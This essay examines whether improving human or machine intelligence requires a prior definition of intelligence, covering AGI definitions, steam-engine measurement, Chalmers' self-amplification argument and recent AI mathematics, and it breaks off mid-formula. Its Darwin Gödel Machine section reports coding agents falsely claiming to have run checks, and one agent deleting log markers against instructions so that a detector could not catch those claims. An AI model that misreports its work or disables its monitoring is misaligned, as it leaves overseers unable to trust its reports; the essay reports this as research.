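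These standards can conflict. Shook and colleagues note that increasing a physiological function can reduce cognitive ability, and that weakening a cognitive function can make a person better off. A soldier who keeps reliving an ambush, for example, might benefit from remembering it less well.

Shook and colleagues consider it a mistake to insist on a single standard, which complicates the case for fixing the standard in advance. They advise stating which kind of standard is in use, who belongs to the comparison group, and whether the goal is normal or optimal functioning. They suggest that when privileged middle-aged men ask a doctor for "normal" functioning, the men may have in mind healthy men in their thirties to fifties. If the doctor accepts that comparison group, the same prescription counts as therapy instead of enhancement.

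Shook and colleagues argue for specifying the task as well, using an analogy with steroids. Steroids mainly add mass and strength, which do little for endurance. Erythropoietin, a hormone, helps with endurance but does little for strength. So even a safe drug that added muscle would not be a general athletic enhancer, though athletes need muscle. An athlete who takes the right drug must also still train properly for a particular sport. Developers therefore have to identify the performance they want to improve, and the athlete they want to help, before they can design a useful intervention.

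The analogy is a good argument against assuming that more of a biological ingredient means more ability. It is a weaker argument against general enhancement, because strength helps in many sports, and Shook and colleagues accept that cross-training has some overall benefits. A drug that did nothing for marathon runners could still be broadly helpful.

Shook and colleagues go further with cognition, doubting that a "generic enhancement to cognitive performance" exists. This is mainly because people assign functions to brain processes based on the tasks their society considers normal, so members of two cultures may disagree about what the same neural change has adjusted. They cite research suggesting that performance on memory tasks, and even concepts of number, vary between cultures.

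This conclusion seems hasty. Two people can both think better after a good night's sleep even if they disagree about what sleep does for the mind. The cultural argument makes it risky to assume that a gain measured in one group will mean the same thing in another, but it doesn't rule out a gain that nearly everyone would recognise.

Shook and colleagues do not deny that cognitive enhancement can be real, and they support further research. But they want better definitions of the terms and of the contexts in which an enhancement is supposed to work. They also hold that only performance in real-world activities can show what an intervention has improved. On their view, researchers can use a definition to decide where to look for an improvement, but they still have to observe it in practice.

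### Knowing what raises intelligence

Unlike Shook and colleagues, TsviBT thinks there is a general intelligence to raise, but in 2026 identified a similar obstacle. TsviBT sees the main barrier to amplifying human intelligence as getting the information to tell which interventions raise general intelligence at all.

TsviBT argues that methods that add a little intelligence may not be much easier to develop than methods that add a lot. TsviBT counts a method as weak if it adds less than one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, and as strong if it adds more than two and a half, or about 38 points. A small gain is no harder to achieve than a large one, but on this view most of the difficulty lies in finding any method that has a genuine and general effect, and whoever finds one can probably develop it into a strong method.

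The example is embryo selection, in which parents having IVF choose among embryos partly by genetic scores. The evidence that this should raise intelligence slightly is also evidence that more powerful genetic methods could raise it a great deal. By contrast, many supposed enhancers improve only alertness, focus or mood, or help only people with a specific impairment. TsviBT doubts that such gains would let someone understand more complex ideas.

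TsviBT argues that giving people an enhancer and then an IQ test is a poor way to find out whether the enhancer works. The effects of weak enhancers are small, vary between people and may take weeks or months to appear. People can also train for most cheap tests, so a volunteer who takes one repeatedly may improve for reasons unrelated to the enhancer. In a study spread across many amateur volunteers, some may inflate their scores to get attention, or because they have deceived themselves.

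A control group would account for some of this, since its members would also improve with practice. But detecting small effects requires large trials. If a supplement added two IQ points, a trial that compared only the final scores of two groups would need roughly 900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Better designs could reduce that number considerably, but a few friends trying supplements at home would still be too small a sample.

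TsviBT had earlier called IQ a sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability. That claim is compatible with these complaints if the proxy's value depends on how it is used. Geneticists can look for variants associated with IQ in large numbers of people who had no reason to train for the test. A score may be good enough for that purpose but a poor guide to whether a pill has helped someone who is taking the test for the tenth time and hopes to do well.

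Knowing that an intervention makes people smarter doesn't guarantee that we could make its effect much larger. TsviBT accepts that people are smarter after good sleep than after bad sleep, but nobody can become a genius by sleeping for twenty hours. Removing lead from drinking water also helps, but as TsviBT points out, it can only be removed once. Both interventions are repairs, which may be why their benefits are limited, but they are still cases where a small, reliable effect can't be scaled into a large one. TsviBT is not very confident in the argument and allows that a repeatable measure of intelligence may be easy enough to develop.

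If TsviBT is right, the claim that we could not recognize an improvement without a good standard also lends some support to the claim that we could not build the improvement, because a builder who can't tell which interventions work can't choose among them. But this builder lacks only a trustworthy test of one quantity, which is much less than a complete account of cognitive functions.

### A definition that can settle a dispute

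Much of the argument about standards for machines concerns the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the breadth of human intellect. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that rival definitions of AGI measure different things, so more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself settle whether a machine qualifies.

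Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge definitions instead of adding another. The question is whether a definition would let independent evaluators decide in public if a given system had met it. Five criteria each receive a grade of high, partial or low:

- **Test:** evaluators can apply the definition and reproduce each other's results, and a system can fail.
- **Breadth:** a system must do well across domains fixed in advance, or on problems it was not prepared for.
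- **Autonomy:** the definition says whether a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** the definition says which people, or what other standard, the system must match.
- **Stability:** nobody can change the rule after seeing the results, and old results remain comparable with new ones.

A separate, ungraded audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the grades because a total would hide the disagreements the exercise is meant to expose.

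| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of performance and generality | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a well-educated adult across a full set of abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
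| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Nothing, because no shared definition is possible or desirable | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Beating people at most cognitive tasks is the definition that makes it easiest to announce AGI, and it has the worst grades of the five definitions that offer a measure. It doesn't specify which people or which tasks, so whoever claims AGI can choose both. But the grades measure how useful a definition is for reaching a public verdict, and a definition could do well on all five criteria while describing intelligence badly.

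Aguilera Briones then tests the definitions on the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the evidence of that period, the claim could hold if AGI means beating people at most tasks. It failed under the definition that requires a full set of abilities, because the systems knew a great deal but were very poor at storing long-term memories. It also failed under the definition based on learning new skills, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. Judging the claim under the economic definition would require evidence about how much human labour the systems could replace.

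AI systems have improved greatly since then, so those verdicts are out of date. But whether the same machines passed depended on the definition, even when two definitions both mentioned a well-educated adult. One required a machine to outperform that adult on many tasks, and the other required it to match the adult on every listed ability. Someone who doesn't say which definition they mean can get credit for passing the harder test when a machine has passed only the easier one.

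Aguilera Briones thinks that without an agreed definition of AGI, whoever supplies one can decide when it has arrived, and can thereby trigger regulations, move investment and alter contracts. The main example is OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. According to public reports, the original terms let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether AGI existed, although it had a financial interest in the answer. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, on which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights depended. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The companies have not explained why, so the case shows that the arrangement was unstable but not that vagueness about AGI was the cause.

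An obvious weakness of the framework, which Aguilera Briones admits, is that one person chose the criteria, selected the definitions and awarded the grades. Nobody knows whether other evaluators would reach the same results. The title also overstates the argument. Aguilera Briones says that researchers can work on deceptive AI, human oversight and dangerous capabilities without deciding what AGI is. The definition must come first only where something such as a contract or a law depends on the label. This supports the claim that we could not know of an improvement, but only for verdicts that the public has reason to accept. It does not support the claim that nobody could build the machine.

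The audit also applies to human enhancement. The DARPA contractors' figures may be accurate, but each contractor picked its own test, and a buyer would be wise to ask why it picked that one.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

The usual objection to defining anything first is that engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made this argument in 2017 after another AI researcher, Ali Rahimi, compared machine learning to alchemy. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun pointed out that the telescope also preceded the theory of optics and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He likened Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt, who greatly improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later helped to found thermodynamics.

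LeCun also thought that demanding theory first had done damage. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, even though the networks often worked. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) adds the example of shipbuilders, who improved their hulls for millennia before anyone had equations for fluid motion.

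This is a strong objection to requiring a theory. But the engineers who improved steam engines had an unusually good standard. They measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot while burning one bushel of coal. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) explains that this figure allowed engineers to compare engines and trace improvement over time.

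*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports how much engineers improved steam engines using duty, a measure of fuel efficiency. John Smeaton varied the parts of a small model engine one at a time until he found the best combination, and in 1772 he built an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double the previous best. Watt's separate condenser, which avoided heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke, raised duty to 18 million and eventually to 26 million. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged customers a third of what they saved on fuel compared with an older engine, which could not be calculated without a way to compare the engines' efficiency.

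Cornish mine managers, who had to import expensive coal from Wales, took measurement further. From 1811 they sponsored *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication that gave the design and duty of each engine. A counter in a locked box recorded the engine's strokes. Between 1821 and 1844, average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. The reports were not the only cause, because Richard Trevithick introduced a new high-pressure engine at about the time they began. But they let every engineer in the county see which designs worked best and copy them.

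The engineers had no theory that could explain these gains. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* recounts that they still thought of the engine as driven by vapour pressure, not as a way of turning heat into work. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated, but within a few years the average Cornish engine exceeded his limit.

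So the steam engine is evidence against needing a theory, but not against needing a standard. It also weakens the premise about location. The engineers had to change particular boilers and valves, but they could find out which changes helped without understanding why. In terms of Marr's cash register, they knew what the machine was for and could change its parts, but they didn't understand much of what happened in between.

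Even the standard could be crude at first. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping out mines from 1712, decades before Watt devised duty, and its owners could tell it worked because the water went down. They needed a finer measure once they wanted to choose between working engines. Duty also wasn't the right standard for owners of coal mines, who had plenty of cheap fuel and little reason to save it. A better engine for a Cornish copper mine was not necessarily better for them.

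Another reply to LeCun is that his history is wrong. Gilbert, an AI critic quoted by VentureBeat, said that earlier engineering of this kind rested on natural science, whereas deep learning rests on a metaphor about neurons. Science did help Watt, who learned from the chemist Joseph Black about latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam. But Watt later denied that the theory had suggested his condenser, and the Cornish engineers made their greatest advances while Palmer, relying on the accepted science, concluded that they were impossible, so the engineers' measurements are a better answer to LeCun than their science.

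*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, extends the objection from engines to minds. It argues that neither gradient descent nor natural selection required anyone to understand intelligence. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its measured error. It needs no theory of intelligence, but it cannot run without that measure, which serves the same purpose as duty did in Cornwall.

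Natural selection is the harder case because it produced human minds without anyone writing down a standard, which shows that a mind can arise without being defined first. It is less encouraging for someone who wants to build a mind on purpose, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and was not directed at producing intelligence.

A standard also matters more for builders of minds than for builders of pumps. A mine owner wanted the water out, and duty measured almost exactly that, per bushel of coal. But as SF's digits showed, a memory score can rise without any improvement in the ability a buyer would want.

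## The case for building and testing first

People who would build first draw a bolder lesson from the Cornish engineers. They argue that a builder searching for something better needs variants and a test that shows which are better, and can work out why later. In 1896, before biologists had rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity, the chemist Cyril Hopkins began sowing only kernels from the maize ears with the most oil. Over the next century, he and his successors at the University of Illinois raised the oil content from about 5% to about 20%.

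Evolution produced human intelligence without even a test for it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that if a process without forethought could do this, people should in principle be able to do it much faster, because they can look ahead. He admits that the inference fails if evolution needed enormous luck. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so we can infer little about the odds from one success.

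### Turing's substitute for a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that if ordinary usage fixed their meanings, an opinion poll would settle the answer, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

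People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on the result of a test, but they may disagree about what the result means. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had volunteers chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and pick out the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who used internet slang, volunteers picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the persona. The persona doubled the score, presumably without a matching increase in the model's ability to think.

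The imitation game is also a poor test for a superhuman mind because it rewards a machine for seeming human. Turing saw that a machine would have to pause over long sums and get some of them wrong, or its speed and accuracy would reveal it. Someone building a superhuman mind can still replace a definition with a test, as Turing did, but needs a different test.

### A capacity that improves itself

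Chalmers tried to make Good's argument for an intelligence explosion precise. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is that there will be AI, which will soon lead to AI+, which will soon lead to AI++.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers who have trained one system can usually improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Whether a method is extendible has little to do with how well its users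 understand the product, since parents understand children better than engineers understand neural networks.

So far the argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity by which any two systems can be compared. Chalmers thought the argument could work without that assumption if there are two suitable capacities, G and H. People must be able to build a machine with more G than they have, and G must make a system better at building systems with more G. H must be a capacity that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming skill, and H some kind of reasoning.

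Write G′(x) for the highest level of G that a system x can give another system. G is self-amplifying if we can build something with more G than we have, and if, among its successors, any proportional increase in G brings at least as large a proportional increase in G′. Suppose the first machine has δ times our level of G. Since we built it, our G′ is at least that high. The machine's G′ is at least δ times ours, so it can build a successor with at least δ times its own G. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If each generation gains 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. H need not rise in proportion to G, as long as a large enough rise in G eventually produces any given level of H.

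Chalmers considered how this might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and G would level off about 21% above where it began. Or G might explode without improving any other capacity that interests us, leaving machines that are superb at programming but no better at making peace. He thought an explosion was more likely to increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy. He also warned that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

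This version doesn't need a definition of intelligence or a list of cognitive functions, but it still needs a measure. A person or machine has to choose which successor to build on, and "10% more" means nothing without a scale. Chalmers points out that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on a rescaled version of it. Programming is a convenient choice for G because software either passes its tests or doesn't. If H is wisdom, the builders could produce an explosion of G and be unable to tell whether H had also increased.

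### Copying a mind and running it faster

A builder who copies a mind can use the original as the standard. Philip Shiu and colleagues took a similar approach in 2024 when they simulated a fruit fly's brain from a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical rule, and specified only which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other neurons involved in feeding, even though they had not programmed in a feeding function. But they still had to decide which details to leave out, and a simulation without hormones or other signals of bodily state can't become hungry. A builder can therefore copy a mind without knowing what its parts are for, but still has to know which parts matter.

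Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more faithfully does not make the emulation more intelligent. To surpass the original, somebody has to redesign the copy, search among altered copies for better ones, or run the copy faster. Redesign requires some understanding of how the copy works, and search requires a test of which copies are better, so running the copy faster looks like the easiest route for a builder who has neither.

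In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993) doubted that speed alone would add much to a mind. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He evidently thought it would not. Extra time would not help a dog follow a proof. "Strong" superhumanity would take something more, though Vinge found it hard to say what.

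The example is less persuasive about people than about dogs. A human mind running a million times faster would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day, and people can write down their results and build on them. If a person could solve a problem given enough time, speed may be all they lack. But some problems may be as far beyond us as the proof is beyond the dog, and thinking faster would not help with those. A faster mind also would not speed up a clinical trial or the growth of a crop.

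Vinge added in brackets that things might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. The hard part is finding a clever rewiring. A builder who didn't know which one to use could try thousands of versions, but would need a test on which a slightly better dog would score slightly higher. A calculus test wouldn't help, because every version would score zero.

Vinge thought it would be much easier to create superhuman minds by improving people than by starting from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Starting from nothing would mean "figuring out first what we really are" and then making machines to match.

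### A memory implant and genetic scores

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a memory implant in epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming new memories. Eight patients looked at an image, waited, and then picked it out from several others. The researchers recorded two groups of neurons during the task, the first of which sends signals to the second, and fitted a mathematical model that predicted the second group's firing from the first's when patients memorised an image successfully. They then stimulated the second group with the predicted pattern while the patient studied a new image. Performance rose by 37%, and by 35% on a later test of images seen up to 75 minutes before.

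The model relates incoming pulses to outgoing ones, and its users need not know what any pattern means. That is good evidence against requiring a full theory of memory. But Hampson and colleagues already knew where to put the electrodes, from decades of research on patients with hippocampal damage, and they knew that they wanted to help with storing memories rather than with another function, such as attention. A team that had to search the whole brain for a useful place to stimulate might not have found one yet.

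A follow-up by Roeder and colleagues in 2024 gave more mixed results. They tested fixed patterns of stimulation in 14 patients, intended to help them remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Recognition changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9% of combinations changed, with more than four improvements for every decline. Nearly all the improvement came from that group, so the implant looks more like a repair than a way to raise a good memory above its natural level.

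Polygenic scores require almost no knowledge of mechanism. Geneticists compare common variants in many people's DNA, estimate how much each variant is associated with a slightly higher or lower result on some measure, and add up the estimates for each person. *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction* (Lee, Wedow and colleagues, 2018) used data from 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants associated with years of schooling, though nobody knows what most of them do in the brain. Its scores accounted for 11 to 13% of the variation in schooling and 7 to 10% of the variation in performance on cognitive tests.

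A genetic score that can predict who will stay longer in school is not enough for choosing an embryo, because a variant may be common among the well educated only because parents who carry it also tend to bring up their children differently. Geneticists can check for this by comparing siblings, who share their parents' circumstances but receive a random half of each parent's genes. In such comparisons, the apparent effect of a schooling score shrinks by nearly half. The check is a good example of how builders can separate cause from association without first having to explain intelligence.

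Embryo selection offered only small gains in 2019, when Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. TsviBT hopes for a gain of more than 50 points, which would require combining far more of the variants linked to higher IQ than ordinary people carry. Expecting that gain means assuming that effects estimated one at a time will still add up in combinations that may never have existed, and the only direct way to test this is to have a child with such a combination.

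### From proof to benchmark

Software is easier to experiment on, but one of the best-known designs for self-improving software rules out experiment. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that contains a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal, along with a component that searches for proofs. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite serves the goal better than continuing to search. This is about the strictest form the demand for definitions can take. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine and that the practical obstacles were large. Useful changes to complicated software seldom come with proofs, so a programmer who required one before every edit would make very few edits.

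Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting and replaced the proof with benchmark tests. They started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system selected an agent from an archive, had it examine its own failures and change its code, and tested the result on programming tasks. Agents that still worked went into the archive, even if they scored worse than their parents, because a poor agent might have a good descendant. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to produce several solutions and choose among them.

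The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, so the improvement was in how the agents used it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that got better at the benchmarks would also get better at modifying itself, which amounts to treating coding as Chalmers's self-amplifying G. They found some support for this, since scores rose less when they kept the agent that made the modifications fixed. But scores did still rise, so ordinary search accounts for part of the gain.

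One of the system's agents also passed a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Some agents had falsely claimed to have run checks on their code, so the researchers tried to evolve agents that made fewer such claims, using markers in the log to detect them. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the detector could no longer identify false claims. Schmidhuber's proofs would not necessarily prevent this, because they would show only that a change serves the goal as written.

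### Results without explanations

By late 2026 AI systems were producing results that most mathematicians would have been proud of, and their makers could not fully explain how. One result concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The task is to find whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In August 2026 the best known method took about 1.307ⁿ, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the growth must remain exponential, so researchers might lower the 1.307 but could never find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to n.

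Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with such a method, which also counts how many settings work. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis around the same time. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes the running time of OpenAI's method as growing roughly like exp(n/√log(n)).

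Taken at face value, that formula improves on 1.307ⁿ only when a puzzle has well over ten thousand variables, and at that size either method would take longer to run than the universe will last. The result is therefore no practical improvement, but it overturned a mathematical hypothesis that researchers had relied on for 25 years, because the hypothesis was about how running time grows and not about any puzzle that people need to solve.

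A second result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Its formula is nearly the same as that of the determinant from school algebra. For a two-by-two grid, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each has more than six billion terms, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, but there are well-known shortcuts for calculating determinants. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for permanents. A Claude research model proved his conjecture in a 70-page paper, which also has a version in Lean.

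These results are strong evidence against the claim that nobody could build a better mind without first defining its functions. Machines that nobody designed function by function have now surpassed every mathematician on these particular problems. Their builders had a rule for adjusting the networks and many ways of scoring the output, but they seem not to have needed a list of the parts of mathematical thinking.

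Nor did they have an account of what the finished networks do. Two interpretability teams are now trying to make models safer without waiting for a complete one. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two reasons for the change: developers need to explain misbehaviour that has already occurred, and models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which the team can measure progress.

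Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. A preliminary estimate for one open model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron can push in a positive or a negative direction) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely and that their firing can be predicted. The commentator Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks this work is important but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each neuron's main job would not explain how millions of them combine to find an algorithm. And if Cammarata is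 right, researchers came to understand these networks after building them, just as thermodynamics was developed after the steam engine.

There are still good reasons to want an explanation of the mechanisms. Engineers change a model's behaviour by "poking and prodding", in the words of Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, and often can't say why a change worked. If they understood the mechanisms well, they might be able to reduce whatever produces deception without changing the rest. Mathematicians want explanations too. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would have preferred a human to refute it and then explain the thinking, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper rates human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

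### Where the answer has no score

In mathematics, a machine can check the answer. Two August 2026 studies of AI systems as safety researchers suggest that the systems do much less well when no machine can check their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI agents to reduce ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents reduced them, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

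In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to judge research instead. They gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

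Nobody has written down what makes a research proposal good, whereas a rate of deception is a number that an agent can reduce. Still, the experts evidently share some standard, even if they can't state it, because otherwise humans could not agree with them 77% of the time. The models' failure therefore can't be explained by the lack of a standard.

Other explanations fit at least as well. The agents in the first study could try an idea, see the result and try again, while a model judging proposals gets one guess and no experiment. Many human researchers would also struggle to predict which of their ideas will work. Training may have included far more examples of code that passes or fails than of proposals that experts ranked. The models could even be right about some pairs where they disagreed with the experts, because the test measures agreement with experts and not whether the research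 succeeded. The sample of 92 pairs is also small, and random guessing would get 55 or more right about one time in 25.

A simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show a model two proposed methods for reducing deception, ask it which will reduce deception more, and then run both. If the model predicted well, the problem with *TASTE* would probably be the missing standard. If it did no better than chance, the problem would be the model's poor foresight, and a better definition of good research would not help much.

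### Whether a test is already a definition

Critics can reply that builders who rely on tests still have to define what they want, since a test is itself a specification. Hopkins had to decide to breed maize for oil. His successors got oilier maize, but its kernels were also smaller and less starchy. A farmer who sold maize by weight would have chosen a different test.

This is largely right, and the mathematical results support it. People had already defined what would count as success. Valiant stated his conjecture in 1979, and computer scientists stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis 25 years before its refutation, both with a precision that few goals outside mathematics have. Even so, a person still has to judge whether the statements checked in Lean match the paper's claims. According to Anthropic's documentation for the permanent result, as NDTV reports, Lean confirms that the proof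 establishes the statements in its formal files, but not that those statements capture everything the paper claims.

But even if this objection is right, a test requires less than people who want definitions first usually ask for. It specifies what success looks like, while they also want to specify the functions and the location of the intervention. Chen Yueh-Han's agents needed a measure of flattery but didn't need a theory of why models flatter. A test can also start out crude and improve. When an agent deletes the markers in its log, the researchers learn that their test was missing something they might not have thought of beforehand, however long they had spent on definitions.

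That kind of correction works only while the builders can recognise a bad result. Zhang and colleagues could see from the log that the agent had cheated. With a mind much more capable than ours, or a change to a person whose effects appear over decades, the builders might not notice a bad result for a long time, and the test they started with would then matter a great deal. Testing first is therefore safest where mistakes are visible, reversible and do little harm, as they can be with software in a sealed environment but not with changes to a child's genome.

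### A proof that learning must fail

Another objection is that building by trial and data will fail however good the test is. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) gave a mathematical argument for this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer with ideal machine-learning tools and unlimited examples of what people do in various situations. The engineer must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves like a human at least slightly more often than chance. They proved that no method can do this efficiently, because an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that almost no computer scientist expects to have efficient solutions. They concluded that learning from data will not produce human-like cognition in practice, and that systems which appear to have it are "decoys".

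They assume that such a program exists and prove that finding it is intractable. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't help the engineer, because the new methods for 3-SAT are still far too slow to count as efficient in the relevant sense.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns designed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier. Similarly, no known efficient method solves every giant sudoku, but people solve the ones in newspapers.

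Guerzhoy saw two barriers to repairing the proof. Its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. They would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of any real learning system to find some patterns more readily than others, since these may happen to suit human behaviour. His reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though it does not show that learning will succeed. It also shifts the demand for a definition from engineers, who can train a system on human writing without one, to anyone who wants to prove that they must fail.

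The theorem is about copying people, which a builder who wants a superhuman mind may not need to do. The model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had to produce a correct proof, and Lean would have accepted the same proof from a system that did not resemble a human mathematician.

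## Whether one general measure of intelligence is enough

Lean can check a proof, but it can't show that the machine that found it has a better mind than ours in general. Some researchers think a single number could measure this. If everything we value in a mind depends on one quantity, a builder only has to raise that quantity, without listing the cognitive functions or deciding which matter.

Intelligence testing gives some support to the idea that one general measure is enough. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the overlap *g*, for general factor. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it means little for a machine that far outperforms all of them. Chalmers also warned that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. For example, a child who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly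 would probably be good at other things too, but a pocket calculator can do little beyond arithmetic.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for any system, including people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula.

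An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each round the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent acts again. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, the best guess may be none or two, and an intelligent player will eventually notice and switch. Chess or an exam can take the same form, as long as someone decides what earns a reward.

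The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

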